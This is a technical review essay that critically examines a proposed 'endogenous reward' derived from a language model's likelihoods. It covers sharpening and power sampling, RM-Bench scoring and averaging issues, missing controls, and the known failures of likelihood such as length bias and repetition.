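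Other training objectives lead to other policies. If the objective includes an entropy bonus at temperature α, the optimal policy is the base model, unchanged, because the inverse soft Bellman operator finds exactly the reward for which the model is soft-optimal. In practice developers usually add a KL penalty instead. With a penalty of weight k for moving away from the base model π, the optimal policy is proportional to π · exp(reward/k). The reward is α log π plus a constant, so this equals

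π^(1 + α/k), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1

When k equals α, the exponent is 2 and training squares the probabilities. For the two-token model the three objectives give:

| Objective | AB | BA | AA | BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward plus entropy bonus at temperature α | 53% | 26% | 20% | 1% |
| Reward minus KL penalty with k = α | 73% | 17% | 10% | under 0.1% |

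A weaker penalty gives a higher exponent. Li and colleagues set k to 0.01 in their training run. With this k and α = 1, the exponent for the plain sum of token rewards would be 101, and the optimal policy would almost always produce the most likely response.

The paper also argues that the procedure works only once, because the trained model is already optimal for any reward extracted from it. This conclusion is right for training without regularisation, since further rounds would not change a model that always writes one response. But the same reasoning would imply that the first round has no effect either, because the base model is already optimal for its own endogenous reward in the soft sense, which includes an entropy bonus. The first round changes the model only because it drops that bonus.

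With a KL penalty, the model keeps changing after the first round. If each round extracts a new reward and penalises movement from the latest model, with k = α, the exponent doubles each time. The probability of AB goes from 53% to 73%, then 93%, then 99.7%. Each round moves the model closer to its most likely response without adding new information.

### Sharpening

Sharpening means moving probability towards responses that are already likely under a model, and its theory predates the term "endogenous reward". Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, used the model's own log-likelihood as a reward and derived the same family of policies, with exponent 1 + 1/β for a KL penalty of weight β. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, restate the result as an exact identity between this kind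 of reinforcement learning and the power distribution, which raises the base model's probability for each response to a power and rescales the results.

Huang and colleagues explain how a model can improve by training on its own judgments, even though this can't create information it lacks. They argue that the gain is computational. A program can easily calculate the likelihood of a given response, but finding the most likely response is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently for every model. The most likely response is therefore a kind of hidden knowledge, and sharpening makes ordinary sampling more likely to produce it. They also prove that methods that learn by sampling from the model need more samples as the probability of the most likely response falls. A reinforcement-learning method that deliberately explores can sometimes avoid this requirement.

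None of this shows that the likeliest response is good, so Huang and colleagues tested whether it is. They drew 50 responses per question from each of seven models on six sets of maths, logic and science questions, and kept the one with the highest log-likelihood. This beat ordinary sampling for every model and every set. It also beat greedy decoding, which takes the likeliest token at each step, in many cases but not all. Correct responses tended to have higher likelihoods than incorrect ones. Drawing more samples sometimes made results worse, which they traced to the model being weak at the task or the selection favouring short answers that skipped the reasoning. Dividing the log-likelihood by the response's length generally gave larger gains, as did choosing the most common final answer.

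### Sampling from the sharpened distribution

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, went after the sharpened distribution without any training. Their sampler writes a stretch of text, picks a random position, rewrites everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version according to how likely the base model finds each. Repeating this approximates the power distribution, for which they used an exponent of 4. They compared it with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, which trained the same models on maths problems with checkable answers. These are the percentages of correct responses on competition maths (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and science questions (GPQA):

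| Model and benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

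Power sampling, which uses only the base model's likelihoods, nearly matched reinforcement learning with GRPO on maths and did better on programming, which GRPO had not trained for. This is good evidence that a base model's probabilities contain usable information about quality. But in the table, low-temperature sampling also achieved most of the gain over ordinary sampling, and it used much less compute, since power sampling generated nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

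Low temperature also raises probabilities to a power, but one token at a time, which gives different results. Karan and Du explain the difference with an example like this one. A model writes "ab" with probability 44%, and "ba" and "bb" with 28% each. Squaring the probabilities of whole responses makes "ab" the most likely, at 55%. Squaring the probabilities of the first token instead makes "b" more likely, because it starts 56% of responses, and "ab" falls to 38%. Low temperature can thus lead the model into an opening with many mediocre continuations. Tomihari and Sato prove that adjusting single tokens cannot, in general, reproduce the power distribution without information about what may follow. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) report that the power distribution differs from the base model mainly at a few points where the model is very uncertain about the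 next token.

### When sharpening helps

Whether sharpening raises accuracy depends on how likelihood and correctness go together for the question at hand. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, give the exact rule. If P is the share of correct responses at the current exponent, then a small increase in the exponent changes P at the rate

P(1 − P) × (average log-likelihood of correct responses − average log-likelihood of incorrect ones)

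Both averages are over responses from the current sharpened distribution. As the exponent grows without limit, that distribution concentrates on either the most likely correct response or the most likely incorrect one, whichever is more likely.

Two invented questions show how much this can vary. On the easy question, the model assigns 30% probability to a single correct response and 1% to each of seventy wrong responses. On the misleading question, it assigns 23% to each of two correct responses, 25% to one wrong response, and 1% to each of twenty-nine other wrong responses.

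| Exponent | Accuracy on the easy question | Accuracy on the treacherous question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (base model) | 30% | 46% |
| 2 | 93% | 62% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 59% |
| 16 | over 99.9% | 35% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% |

*Sharpen Without Search* (2026) describes the case of the easy question, where the model gives the correct answer a higher probability than any single wrong one but usually answers wrongly because there are so many wrong answers. In that paper, training a model to imitate its own power distribution raised accuracy by up to 23.0 points on MATH500 and 27.3 points on the school maths set GSM8K. The treacherous question is a problem for Theorem 2, whose trained model corresponds to the bottom row.

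The best exponent also varies across real questions. Xiao and colleagues tried exponents from 1 to 16 on 20 questions from MATH500. Accuracy was highest at 2 for some questions and at 16 for others. The best single exponent, 2, gave accuracy 13 points lower than using the best exponent for each question would have. Karan and Du's choice of 4 gave accuracy 17 points lower.

Later tests have been less favourable than Karan and Du's. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied their method to Qwen3-4B-Base on problems from AIME, a hard school mathematics competition. On the 2025 problems, the method raised accuracy from 9.58% with ordinary sampling to 13.75%, but greedy decoding reached 13.33%. On the 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, the method did no better than ordinary sampling, and greedy decoding did better than both. Across the AIME problems, the share of responses without a final answer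 rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition nearly doubled, to 13.1%.

*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) concludes that sampling faithfully from the power distribution helps only when the base model is already reasonably good at the task. On the weaker Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, a more faithful method scored 43.6% on MATH500, against 46.6% for *Power-SMC* (2026), a faster and rougher sampler. The exact power distribution also favours short responses, because a response's probability shrinks as tokens are added. Rougher methods avoid this bias because they never reach the exact distribution. Karan and Du's sampler produced responses averaging 679 tokens, compared with 600 from the base model, which suggests that it did not reach the exact distribution either. Some of the success of power sampling may therefore depend on not reaching the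 optimum described in Theorem 2.

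## How the reward scored on preference benchmarks

The simplest test of a reward model uses pairs of responses in which one is already known to be better. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model scores the better response higher, and guessing gives 50%. Li and colleagues ran three tests of this kind and describe the results as initial. They base their boldest claim on RM-Bench, where EndoRM scored 70.2% and the best trained reward model in their comparison scored 70.1%.

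### How RM-Bench pairs its responses

Older benchmarks often took the better response from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model, so a reward model could do well by recognising the strong model's style. In *RM-BENCH*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) removed most of this shortcut by having a single model, GPT-4o, write nearly all of the responses. Their benchmark has 1,327 prompts in four domains.

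For the 129 chat prompts, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer, then inserted a factual error into it after being shown many examples of corrupted sentences. In one pair about Schrödinger's cat, the only important change is from "superposition" to "entanglement". Human annotators checked both versions. For the 529 maths prompts and 228 code prompts, Liu and colleagues sampled several answers from GPT-4o and kept one correct and one incorrect, using known solutions and unit tests to tell them apart.

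The safety domain has 441 prompts. Of these, 284 are harmful requests, for which the chosen response is a refusal and the rejected response is a harmful answer from an "uncensored" version of Llama. The other 157 only sound alarming, like a question about killing an enemy in a video game. For these, the chosen response is a helpful answer and the rejected one is a refusal written by GPT-4o, which was instructed to be over-cautious.

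Every response also comes in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Pairing the three chosen versions with the three rejected ones gives nine comparisons per prompt, three at each difficulty level. The two responses have the same style in "normal" comparisons. The chosen response is more detailed or more heavily formatted in "easy" comparisons, and the rejected response is in "hard" ones. A reward model that always preferred the more detailed or formatted response would therefore get every easy comparison right and every hard one wrong.

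Liu and colleagues also checked whether accuracy on RM-Bench predicts how well a language model performs after training on the reward. Using four reward models from one family, they found a correlation of 0.55 with results on maths, code and safety tasks (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 for an older benchmark, RewardBench. A good RM-Bench score is therefore encouraging, but it only roughly predicts performance after training.

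### EndoRM's scores

Li and colleagues computed EndoRM's scores from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model with 7 billion parameters. They used the same model for three judges that also need no further training. The generative verifier answers whether a response is good, the pairwise judge answers whether the second of two responses is better, and the pointwise judge gives each response a mark from 1 to 10. For context they added published results for trained reward models, two of which appear here:

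| Comparisons | EndoRM | Generative verifier | Pairwise judge | Pointwise judge | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Nemotron-340B-Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 84.7 | 60.1 | 55.1 | 42.7 | 69.5 | 71.2 |
| Maths | 56.7 | 58.5 | 50.8 | 29.8 | 60.6 | 59.8 |
| Code | 53.2 | 36.8 | 50.6 | 15.5 | 54.5 | 59.4 |
| Safety | 91.2 | 86.4 | 80.4 | 75.5 | 95.7 | 87.5 |
| Easy | 86.9 | 70.7 | 70.3 | 57.7 | 89.0 | 81.0 |
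| Normal | 74.4 | 65.3 | 62.3 | 43.8 | 74.7 | 71.4 |
| Hard | 49.4 | 57.8 | 51.7 | 57.7 | 46.6 | 56.1 |
| Average as printed | 70.2 | 64.6 | 61.4 | 44.2 | 70.1 | 69.5 |

EndoRM's chat score is 13.5 points higher than Nemotron's. It also exceeds 78.6, the best chat score among the top 20 models that Liu and colleagues listed. With only 129 prompts, the margin of error is around six points, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

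The way the chat pairs were made may be part of the explanation. Each wrong answer is a correct answer with an error edited in, and a language model that has learned the subject should assign the edited word a low probability. GPT-4o made the maths and code errors unintentionally while writing, so they may look natural. EndoRM scored 56.7% on maths and 53.2% on code, below Skywork on both and not far above guessing.

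EndoRM also shares the weakness that RM-Bench was designed to expose, a tendency to favour style over correctness. Its accuracy falls from 86.9% on easy comparisons to 49.4% on hard ones, where the wrong answer has the more attractive style. That is no better than chance. The generative verifier, running on the same model, got 57.8% of the hard comparisons right and also beat EndoRM on maths.

Some of the judges' low scores may be due more to ties than to poor judgment. RM-Bench counts a comparison as correct only if the chosen response scores strictly higher, and a judge with ten possible marks will often give both responses the same mark. That would explain why the pointwise judge scored 15.5% on code, where guessing gets 50%. The verifier's 36.8% on code is harder to explain, because probabilities rarely tie exactly. Either the verifier usually preferred the wrong program, or the experiment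 recorded only its "YES" or "NO" rather than its probability. Li and colleagues do not report which, and their reward's lead over the best untrained judge depends partly on this.

(The pointwise judge's results probably also contain a misprint. Its easy and hard scores are identical, and its easy, normal and hard scores average 53.1, not 44.2.)

### A lead that depends on the averaging

EndoRM's four domain scores average 71.5, but the printed average is 70.2, which is the mean of its easy, normal and hard scores. Both methods give the same average for the trained models because Liu and colleagues gave each domain equal weight throughout.

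Li and colleagues most likely pooled all the prompts when they calculated the averages for their own methods. Weighting each domain by its number of prompts gives 70.3 for EndoRM and also comes within half a point of the printed average for each of the three judges. Weighting the domains equally misses the printed averages by one to four points.

If so, the comparison of 70.2 with 70.1 mixes two methods. Applying one method to both models gives:

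| Weighting | EndoRM | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Each domain counts equally | 71.5 | 70.1 |
| Each prompt counts equally | 70.3 | 72.1 |

Skywork is ahead in maths, code and safety. EndoRM's lead under equal weights comes entirely from chat, which has a tenth of the prompts but a quarter of the weight. Neither weighting is wrong, but a claim to surpass trained reward models shouldn't depend on which one is used. It is fairer to say that EndoRM roughly matched the best of the reward models that Liu and colleagues tested in 2024, which is still impressive for a method with no reward training of its own. Its lead over the untrained judges is better supported, since it holds under both weightings.

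### Most of the score comes from the opening

EndoRM weights token h of a response by max(γ^(h−1), β), which favours the opening. With γ = 0.95 and β = 0, the settings for Multifaceted-Bench, the first 14 tokens of a long response carry about half of the weight and the first 60 carry about 95%. Even a serious error in the third paragraph could therefore leave the score almost unchanged.

The RM-Bench settings give late tokens at least 3% of the first token's weight, but in a 500-token response, roughly the length of a detailed maths answer, the first 49 tokens still carry half the weight. An arithmetic error at token 300 therefore has little direct effect on the total. This may be another reason why EndoRM did so much better on chat, where an error can appear in the first sentence.

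The unweighted sum already accounts for the influence of earlier tokens on later ones, because the probability of each token depends on everything before it. Li and colleagues give this influence as their reason for the weights, but it doesn't require them. The weights also let the arbitrary constants in the logits back into the score.

The style results also suggest that the weighted score behaves differently from the reward in the theorems. The unweighted sum ranks responses by log-likelihood, which falls with every token added. Concise chat answers in RM-Bench average 40 tokens and detailed ones about 350. If each token had a log-probability of −0.5, the concise answer would score −20 and the detailed one −175, a gap too large for any plausible difference in content to close. In two of the three easy comparisons, the wrong answer is concise and the correct one is longer, so the unweighted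 sum should get most of those wrong, but EndoRM got 86.9% of the easy comparisons right.

The weights account for some of this reversal. Under the RM-Bench settings, the same two answers would score about −7 and −11 before the soft values are included, which is close enough that other differences could determine which answer scores higher. The soft values may explain the rest of the reversal, but the published results can't separate the two effects.

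### Missing controls

Li and colleagues used different values of γ and β on different benchmarks. They do not explain how they chose these values or report results for any others. If they tried several settings on RM-Bench and kept the best, the reported score is somewhat too high. Even a little tuning would matter for the comparison with Skywork, because 0.1 points is about 12 of the benchmark's 11,943 comparisons.

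Li and colleagues do not report preference benchmark scores for an unweighted version of EndoRM, which would have been the natural control because it is the reward that the theorems describe. Scoring it would have taken very little extra computation, since the logits already computed for EndoRM can be summed with any weights. They also do not report scores for the model's plain log-likelihood or for a weighted log-likelihood without the soft values, both of which can be computed from the same logits.

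The closest available comparison is from Liu and colleagues, who scored responses using only the log-likelihoods from four versions of Tulu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model. The four versions' accuracy on RM-Bench ranged from 44.6% to 54.4%. EndoRM did far better, but it uses Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a different and newer model, so we can't tell from the gap how much the weights or soft values contributed.

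### The tested model had already learned preferences

The central claim is that next-token prediction alone produces a good reward model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is a poor test of that claim because its developers trained it extensively on preferences.

Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes three stages of training after pre-training. The developers first fine-tuned the models on over a million example answers, then trained them with DPO on about 150,000 preference pairs. Most of the DPO stage concerned tasks such as maths, code and following instructions, where automatic checks, supplemented by human review, could separate good responses from bad ones. Finally, they ran reinforcement learning against a separate reward model, trained on pairs that people and machines had labelled for truthfulness, helpfulness, conciseness, relevance, harmlessness and lack of bias.

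This puts the model outside Li and colleagues' definition of "base model", even though that definition is broad and covers both pre-training and supervised fine-tuning. The experiment therefore doesn't test the kind of model their theory describes.

Preference training can put a learned reward directly into the quantity that EndoRM measures. If training reached the optimal policy for a KL penalty of weight 0.1, and the developers' reward model rated one response a point higher than another, the higher-rated response would gain 10 points of log-likelihood relative to the other. Real training stops short of this optimum, so the size of the effect in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is unknown, but some of the reward that EndoRM extracts could come from the kind of reward model it is meant to replace.

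The prompt template that Li and colleagues print may weaken the effect. It puts both the query and the response inside the user's message, under separate headings, so the model scores the response as text that a user has supplied. Preference training mainly shapes the model's own replies, and experiments would be needed to show how much of it carries over to text in the user's message.

The obvious way to answer this question is to repeat the test on Qwen2.5-7B, the version without instruction tuning. A similar score would be strong evidence for the claim about next-token prediction, and a much lower one would suggest that the original score came mostly from preference training. The control would still be imperfect, because the Qwen Team also used reward models to filter synthetic text for pre-training.

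So far, the result supports a narrower claim, that a developer who already has a preference-trained model may be able to rank responses with it without training another reward model. That would be useful, but it wouldn't show that the preference data was unnecessary. This objection doesn't apply to the comparison with the three judges, because they ran on the same model and so had the same training.

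### Refusals and the safety score

The safety score of 91.2% is especially suspect, although the explanation that follows is an untested inference from how the benchmark works.

Every safety comparison pairs a refusal with an answer. A reward model that always preferred the refusal would be right for 284 of the 441 prompts, or 64%, so EndoRM must distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones to score higher. An instruction-tuned model has learned to do this in the first few words of its response, giving a high probability to a stock apology after a harmful request and to the start of an answer after a harmless one.

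EndoRM gives extra weight to those first few words. Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o to begin the over-cautious refusals with "I'm sorry, I can't help with that," which is about eleven tokens. In a response of 25 tokens, the average for the concise safety answers, the first eleven carry about two-thirds of the weight. In a formatted response of 385 tokens, they still carry a third.

EndoRM may therefore be detecting whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct would have refused, which its developers trained it to do. This would still be a usable safety signal, but it would reveal little about what a model learns from predicting ordinary text. Rescoring the pairs without the first sentence of each refusal would show how much the scores depend on those sentences.

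### Changing the standard with an instruction

RM-Bench mostly tests correctness and safety, which is too narrow to establish whether EndoRM is a "generalist" reward model. Li and colleagues tested this on Multifaceted-Bench, where each prompt comes with an instruction describing what a particular user wants. The instruction goes in the system prompt, and EndoRM scores the response as usual. It averaged 59.3%, compared with 56.9% for the pairwise judge, 47.7% for the verifier and 34.4% for the pointwise judge.

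EndoRM came first on all five parts of the benchmark. Its lead over the pairwise judge ranged from 0.3 points on UltraFeedback prompts to 6.9 points on Chatbot Arena prompts. These are modest gains on a task where guessing gets 50%, and the comparison included no trained reward models. The settings also put nearly all the weight on the first 60 tokens. A formal tone or simple vocabulary may be obvious by then, but it is harder to tell whether the answer will be as thorough as requested.

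A smaller experiment gives clearer evidence that instructions change the reward. The Domain-Specific Preference dataset contains preferences for four fields, and its creators published a system prompt for each. Li and colleagues scored all four test sets under all four prompts:

| System prompt | Academy | Business | Literature and art | Entertainment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academy | 76.9 | 67.2 | 57.5 | 52.6 |
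| Business | 65.1 | 69.2 | 51.4 | 51.2 |
| Literature and art | 32.0 | 32.9 | 63.0 | 36.1 |
| Entertainment | 30.4 | 38.7 | 38.7 | 72.1 |

On each test set, the matching prompt gives the highest accuracy. On the business set, it beats the academic prompt by only two points, perhaps because people in the two fields prefer similar writing. The scores in the thirties show that the prompt affects the ranking, since accuracy would otherwise be the same in every row. Replacing the academic prompt with the entertainment one reverses many of the choices on academic questions.

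This is good evidence that EndoRM responds to instructions, but any competent language model should do the same. A model told to write for entertainment gives higher probability to entertaining text, so a score built from its probabilities will favour that text. The test may also be easier than it looks if the dataset's creators used the same system prompts to produce the preferred responses, because EndoRM then only had to match each response to the prompt that produced it. A run with no system prompt would have shown how much accuracy each instruction adds.

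### A later test with a different result

Zhou and Li's *RMGAP*, a benchmark from May 2026, examines the same ability more thoroughly. They argue that RM-Bench and similar tests assume everyone shares a single preference. That criticism applies to choices of style, but less to maths answers, which are right or wrong for everybody.

The benchmark has 1,097 sets of four responses that address the same question but differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. For each response, a language model wrote a request that the response fits better than the other three do. In a set about armed robbery, for example, a terse definition fits a request from somebody preparing legal documents, while a chatty explanation fits one from somebody planning a safety workshop for teenagers. Each request also has two paraphrases, which are used to test whether the wording matters.

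Zhou and Li tested EndoRM on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model used in the original experiments. "Best of four" in this table is the share of cases in which the right response scored highest in its set, for which guessing gives 25%:

| Method | Pairs | Best of four |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.0 | 49.2 |
| Generative verifier | 66.8 | 43.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 64.7 | 42.1 |
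| EndoRM | 61.3 | 37.2 |
| Listwise judge | 58.2 | 36.8 |
| Pointwise judge | 43.8 | 20.0 |

The verifier trailed EndoRM by 5.6 points on RM-Bench but led it by 5.5 here. It won in chat, writing and reasoning, while EndoRM won in safety by one point. The older Skywork model, which EndoRM had roughly matched, scored 3.4 points higher than EndoRM here, and its successor scored nearly nine points higher. Matching the leading reward model of 2024 is therefore weak evidence that EndoRM matches current ones. EndoRM was more stable than the verifier. It ranked all four responses identically under all three wordings in at least 44% of cases, compared with 35% for the verifier.

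Zhou and Li removed every response that contained a standard refusal from this test, yet safety was still EndoRM's best domain, at 68.9%, so refusals can't explain that score. But all the responses are safe answers to harmless questions, so the test measures sensitivity to style and doesn't explain the RM-Bench safety score.

There are several possible reasons for the reversal. Zhou and Li calculated the verifier's score from the log-probability of "YES", which rules out most ties. They also changed EndoRM by adding up log-probabilities with a discount of γ = 0.93 and leaving out both the soft values and the 3% floor. This makes the score independent of the arbitrary constants in the logits, but it replaces the original paper's formula with a log-likelihood that depends mostly on the opening of the response. The first 60 tokens carry almost 99% of the weight, and the average response in the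 writing domain has 1,454 tokens. Writing was EndoRM's worst domain, at 56.8%.

Language models wrote the benchmark's requests and responses, and people inspected only a fifth of the sets. The benchmark is not an independent test, since Yi-Chen Li is also the first author of the paper that introduced EndoRM. That overlap makes the unflattering result somewhat more credible, but a replication by a separate group would still be useful. *LC-ERD*, which comes from a separate group, reports reasoning accuracy 8.5% to 14.2% above endogenous-reward baselines, but those figures measure models after training, not the ranking of fixed responses.

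Other work suggests that trained reward models may keep an advantage on unfamiliar text. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compares reward models that use a language model's token probabilities with ones that add a separate output layer, training both on preferences. Its analysis indicates that the first kind relies more on the particular tokens in a response, while the second generalises through the model's internal representation of the whole text. EndoRM isn't itself trained on preferences, so the analysis applies to it only by analogy. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) pursue a general reward model more directly, by pre-training one to tell different policies apart.

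## Whether the reward says more than likelihood

EndoRM's benchmark scores come from a weighted formula, but the reward in Li and colleagues' theorems is a plain sum of token rewards. That sum ranks answers to the same prompt exactly as their log-likelihood under the model does, so sorting by likelihood gives the same order without soft values or inverse reinforcement learning. The objection is that calling the sum a reward adds nothing to the ranking.

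The overlap extends to the size of the differences. With α = 1, putting the endogenous reward into the Bradley-Terry formula gives

P(A preferred to B) = π(A) / (π(A) + π(B))

where π is the model's probability for the whole response. If A is ten times as probable as B, the formula predicts that people choose A 91% of the time. The log-likelihoods of two long responses can easily differ by 20 points, and the formula then leaves about one chance in 500 million that anyone prefers the less likely one. Real judges are much less unanimous. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench*, put the ceiling on accuracy for older preference test sets at 60% to 70%, because the people who labelled them disagreed with one another. So even where the reward ranks responses well, it is a poor guide to how strongly people will prefer one of them.

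### What defenders can reply

Li and colleagues state the identity themselves. One could read their paper as an explanation of why scoring by likelihood works. That would be useful, since they describe earlier methods of using a model's own judgments as "fundamentally heuristic". But the explanation holds only to the extent that the people who wrote the training text were pursuing what we want from a response.

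A better defence is that likelihood may already reflect knowledge of quality. A model can't predict the next line of a proof well without learning some mathematics, and it will then tend to give mistakes a low probability. Huang and colleagues found that correct answers tended to have higher likelihoods than incorrect ones, which supports this. I think the whole claim depends on this defence. But if we accept it, the claim becomes an empirical one about likelihood, which the derivation from inverse reinforcement learning can't settle.

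Instructions also change the ranking, as the experiment with four professional system prompts showed, so the reward is more than a record of how common a text is. But an instruction changes the likelihood in exactly the same way. Bayes' rule shows what it contributes. For a response y, a question x and an instruction c,

log π(y | x, c) ≈ log π(y | x) + log P(c | x, y) − log P(c | x)

The relation is approximate because a real model's probabilities with and without the instruction need not be consistent. The last term is the same for every response. The middle term measures how strongly the response suggests that somebody gave the instruction. If the instruction is to answer as an expert would, this measure comes close to a judgment of quality.

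But this judgment is added to the response's log-likelihood without the instruction, which may outweigh it. Suppose response A has a log-likelihood of −20 without the instruction and B has −26, but B fits the instruction 50 times as well. The instruction raises B's score by 3.9 points relative to A's, but A still scores 2.1 points higher. A good instruction can make likelihood a more useful score, but the reward is still a restatement of likelihood.

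The last reply is that token rewards might show which step of a solution went wrong, which a total score can't. Jiangnan Li and colleagues illustrate this with a wage problem in which somebody earns $10 an hour for 40 hours and 1.2 times that rate for another five hours. They changed 1.2 to 2.2 in a correct solution, which raised the answer from $460 to $510. The reward fell at the wrong digit and at the wrong answer, and changed little elsewhere.

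They also compared training on token rewards with training on the same total reward given at the end of the response. Token rewards gave a higher win rate against the fine-tuned starting model in all twelve comparisons, which covered four models and three sets of prompts. The gaps ranged from 0.6 to 14.4 points, and the three largest were all for Mistral-7B.

This is a good argument for token rewards in training, but it doesn't favour the endogenous reward specifically, since Jiangnan Li and colleagues' reward leaves out the soft values. The advantage also comes from less noise rather than more information. A token can't affect the rewards of the tokens before it, so both versions push the model in the same direction on average.

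### Length

If the reward is likelihood, its usefulness depends on how well likelihood tracks quality. The most obvious problem is length. A token's log-probability is never above zero, so each extra token lowers the response's total or leaves it unchanged.

Jiangnan Li and colleagues give a short proof that maximising this total favours ending early. Suppose that at some point in a response the end token is at least as probable as any other token. Stopping there adds the end token's log-probability to the total. Continuing adds another token's log-probability, which is no higher, and then terms that are all zero or negative, so no continuation can give a higher total than stopping.

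The paper calls the assumption mild, but it fails in the middle of a sentence, where a competent model gives the end token almost no probability. Where it holds, greedy decoding would stop anyway. The bias towards stopping can occur even where the assumption fails, because stopping scores higher whenever the end token is more probable than the whole of the best continuation. Suppose the end token has a probability of 1%, and the best continuation runs for 30 tokens with a probability of 80% each. The whole continuation then has a probability of about 0.12%, so the total favours stopping, although the model would almost always go on.

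The same arithmetic lets a short, useless answer beat a long, good one. These are invented figures for three answers to the question of why the sky is blue:

| Answer | Tokens | Probability of each token | Total log-likelihood | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know." | 5 | 20% | −8.0 | −1.61 |
| A correct explanation | 60 | 80% | −13.4 | −0.22 |
| The same explanation with 40 tokens of repetition | 100 | 80%, then 95% | −15.4 | −0.15 |

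Ranking the answers by total score puts "I don't know" first. The usual remedy, dividing the total by length, puts it last but moves the padded explanation to the top, because predictable filler raises the average.

### Many ways to say the same thing

Likelihood also penalises an answer that can be worded in many ways. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) asked GPT-3 for the most populous nation in North America, and it gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". When they replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A.", "Canada" became the more probable answer, because the correct answer's probability is split among its wordings and the rarer one gets only a small share.

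Suppose a model gives 70% of its probability to the right idea, spread evenly over ten phrasings, and 10% to "I don't know". Each correct phrasing has a probability of 7%, so all ten get a lower reward than "I don't know". A paragraph-long answer has far more than ten phrasings, so its probability is split even further.

A better language model wouldn't fix this, because people also vary their wording, and a model that imitated them perfectly would split its probability in the same way. The resulting ranking would even be correct under Li and colleagues' theorems, since their "true reward" ranks responses by their likelihood under the expert.

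Holtzman and colleagues correct for the effect by dividing an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a generic lead-in, such as "the answer is:". With the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy on OpenBookQA's science questions from 33.2% to 58.0%, and on CommonsenseQA from 61.0% to 66.7%. On the easier half of ARC, another set of school science questions, it lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3%. Raw likelihood can greatly understate what a model knows, but the correction sometimes discards useful information.

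*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that paraphrases can't change the winner of a multiple-choice question when the total probability of everything outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two. If the top two have 50% and 30%, and strings outside the list have 15%, the top option stays first. Two responses of a hundred tokens will almost never meet this condition, because nearly all the probability lies on other responses.

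### When the likeliest text is bad

The best-known evidence against likelihood as a measure of quality comes from old models. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) presents a search program for machine translation that always finds the most probable translation. Since adding a word never raises a translation's probability, the program can abandon any partial translation that is already less probable than the best complete one found so far.

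They ran the exact search on 2,169 sentences, translating from English into German. For 51.8% of them, the most probable translation was empty. The usual method, beam search, keeps only a few of the best partial translations at each step. When it kept ten, it never returned an empty translation, and it scored 30.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The exact search scored 2.1. So finding translations with a higher "reward" made the results much worse.

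Length explains most of this. On the sentences where Stahlberg and Byrne could test it, dividing by length raised the score of exact search from 27.2 to 36.4, just below the 37.0 of beam search. They conclude that this does not fix the underlying modelling problem, though the remaining gap is small. A larger model also did better, ranking the empty translation first for 25.8% of sentences.

The problem can affect the ranking of ordinary candidates as well as the top choice. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) lists the ten most probable translations of one sentence, with the empty translation first and the best one tenth.

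In open-ended writing, the typical failure is repetition. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), Holtzman, Buys and colleagues had GPT-2 continue a story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. With beam search, it soon began repeating the name of a Mexican university. For the vast majority of phrases they tested, each repetition made the next one more probable. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) reports that choosing the most probable token at each step gave continuations in which 43% of short word sequences were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text.

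In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) had 146 crowdworkers rate the quality of 100 GPT-2 continuations that covered a wide range of likelihoods. Average ratings rose with log-likelihood up to about −58 and then fell. Length is unlikely to explain the reversal, since the printed examples are of similar length and the main experiments fixed every sample at 30 tokens. At that length, −58 corresponds to an average probability of about 14% per token.

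One of their prompts was about the Atlanta Falcons, an American football team. A reasonable continuation had a log-likelihood of −74, while one that mostly copied the prompt had −14. If log-likelihood were the reward, the copy would score 60 points higher.

Despite these results, likelihood may work quite well for ranking a handful of ordinary samples. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, more than 99.5% of GPT-2's samples fell below the turning point, in the range where higher likelihood generally meant better text. The problem arises when a method searches hard for the highest score, as reinforcement learning does.

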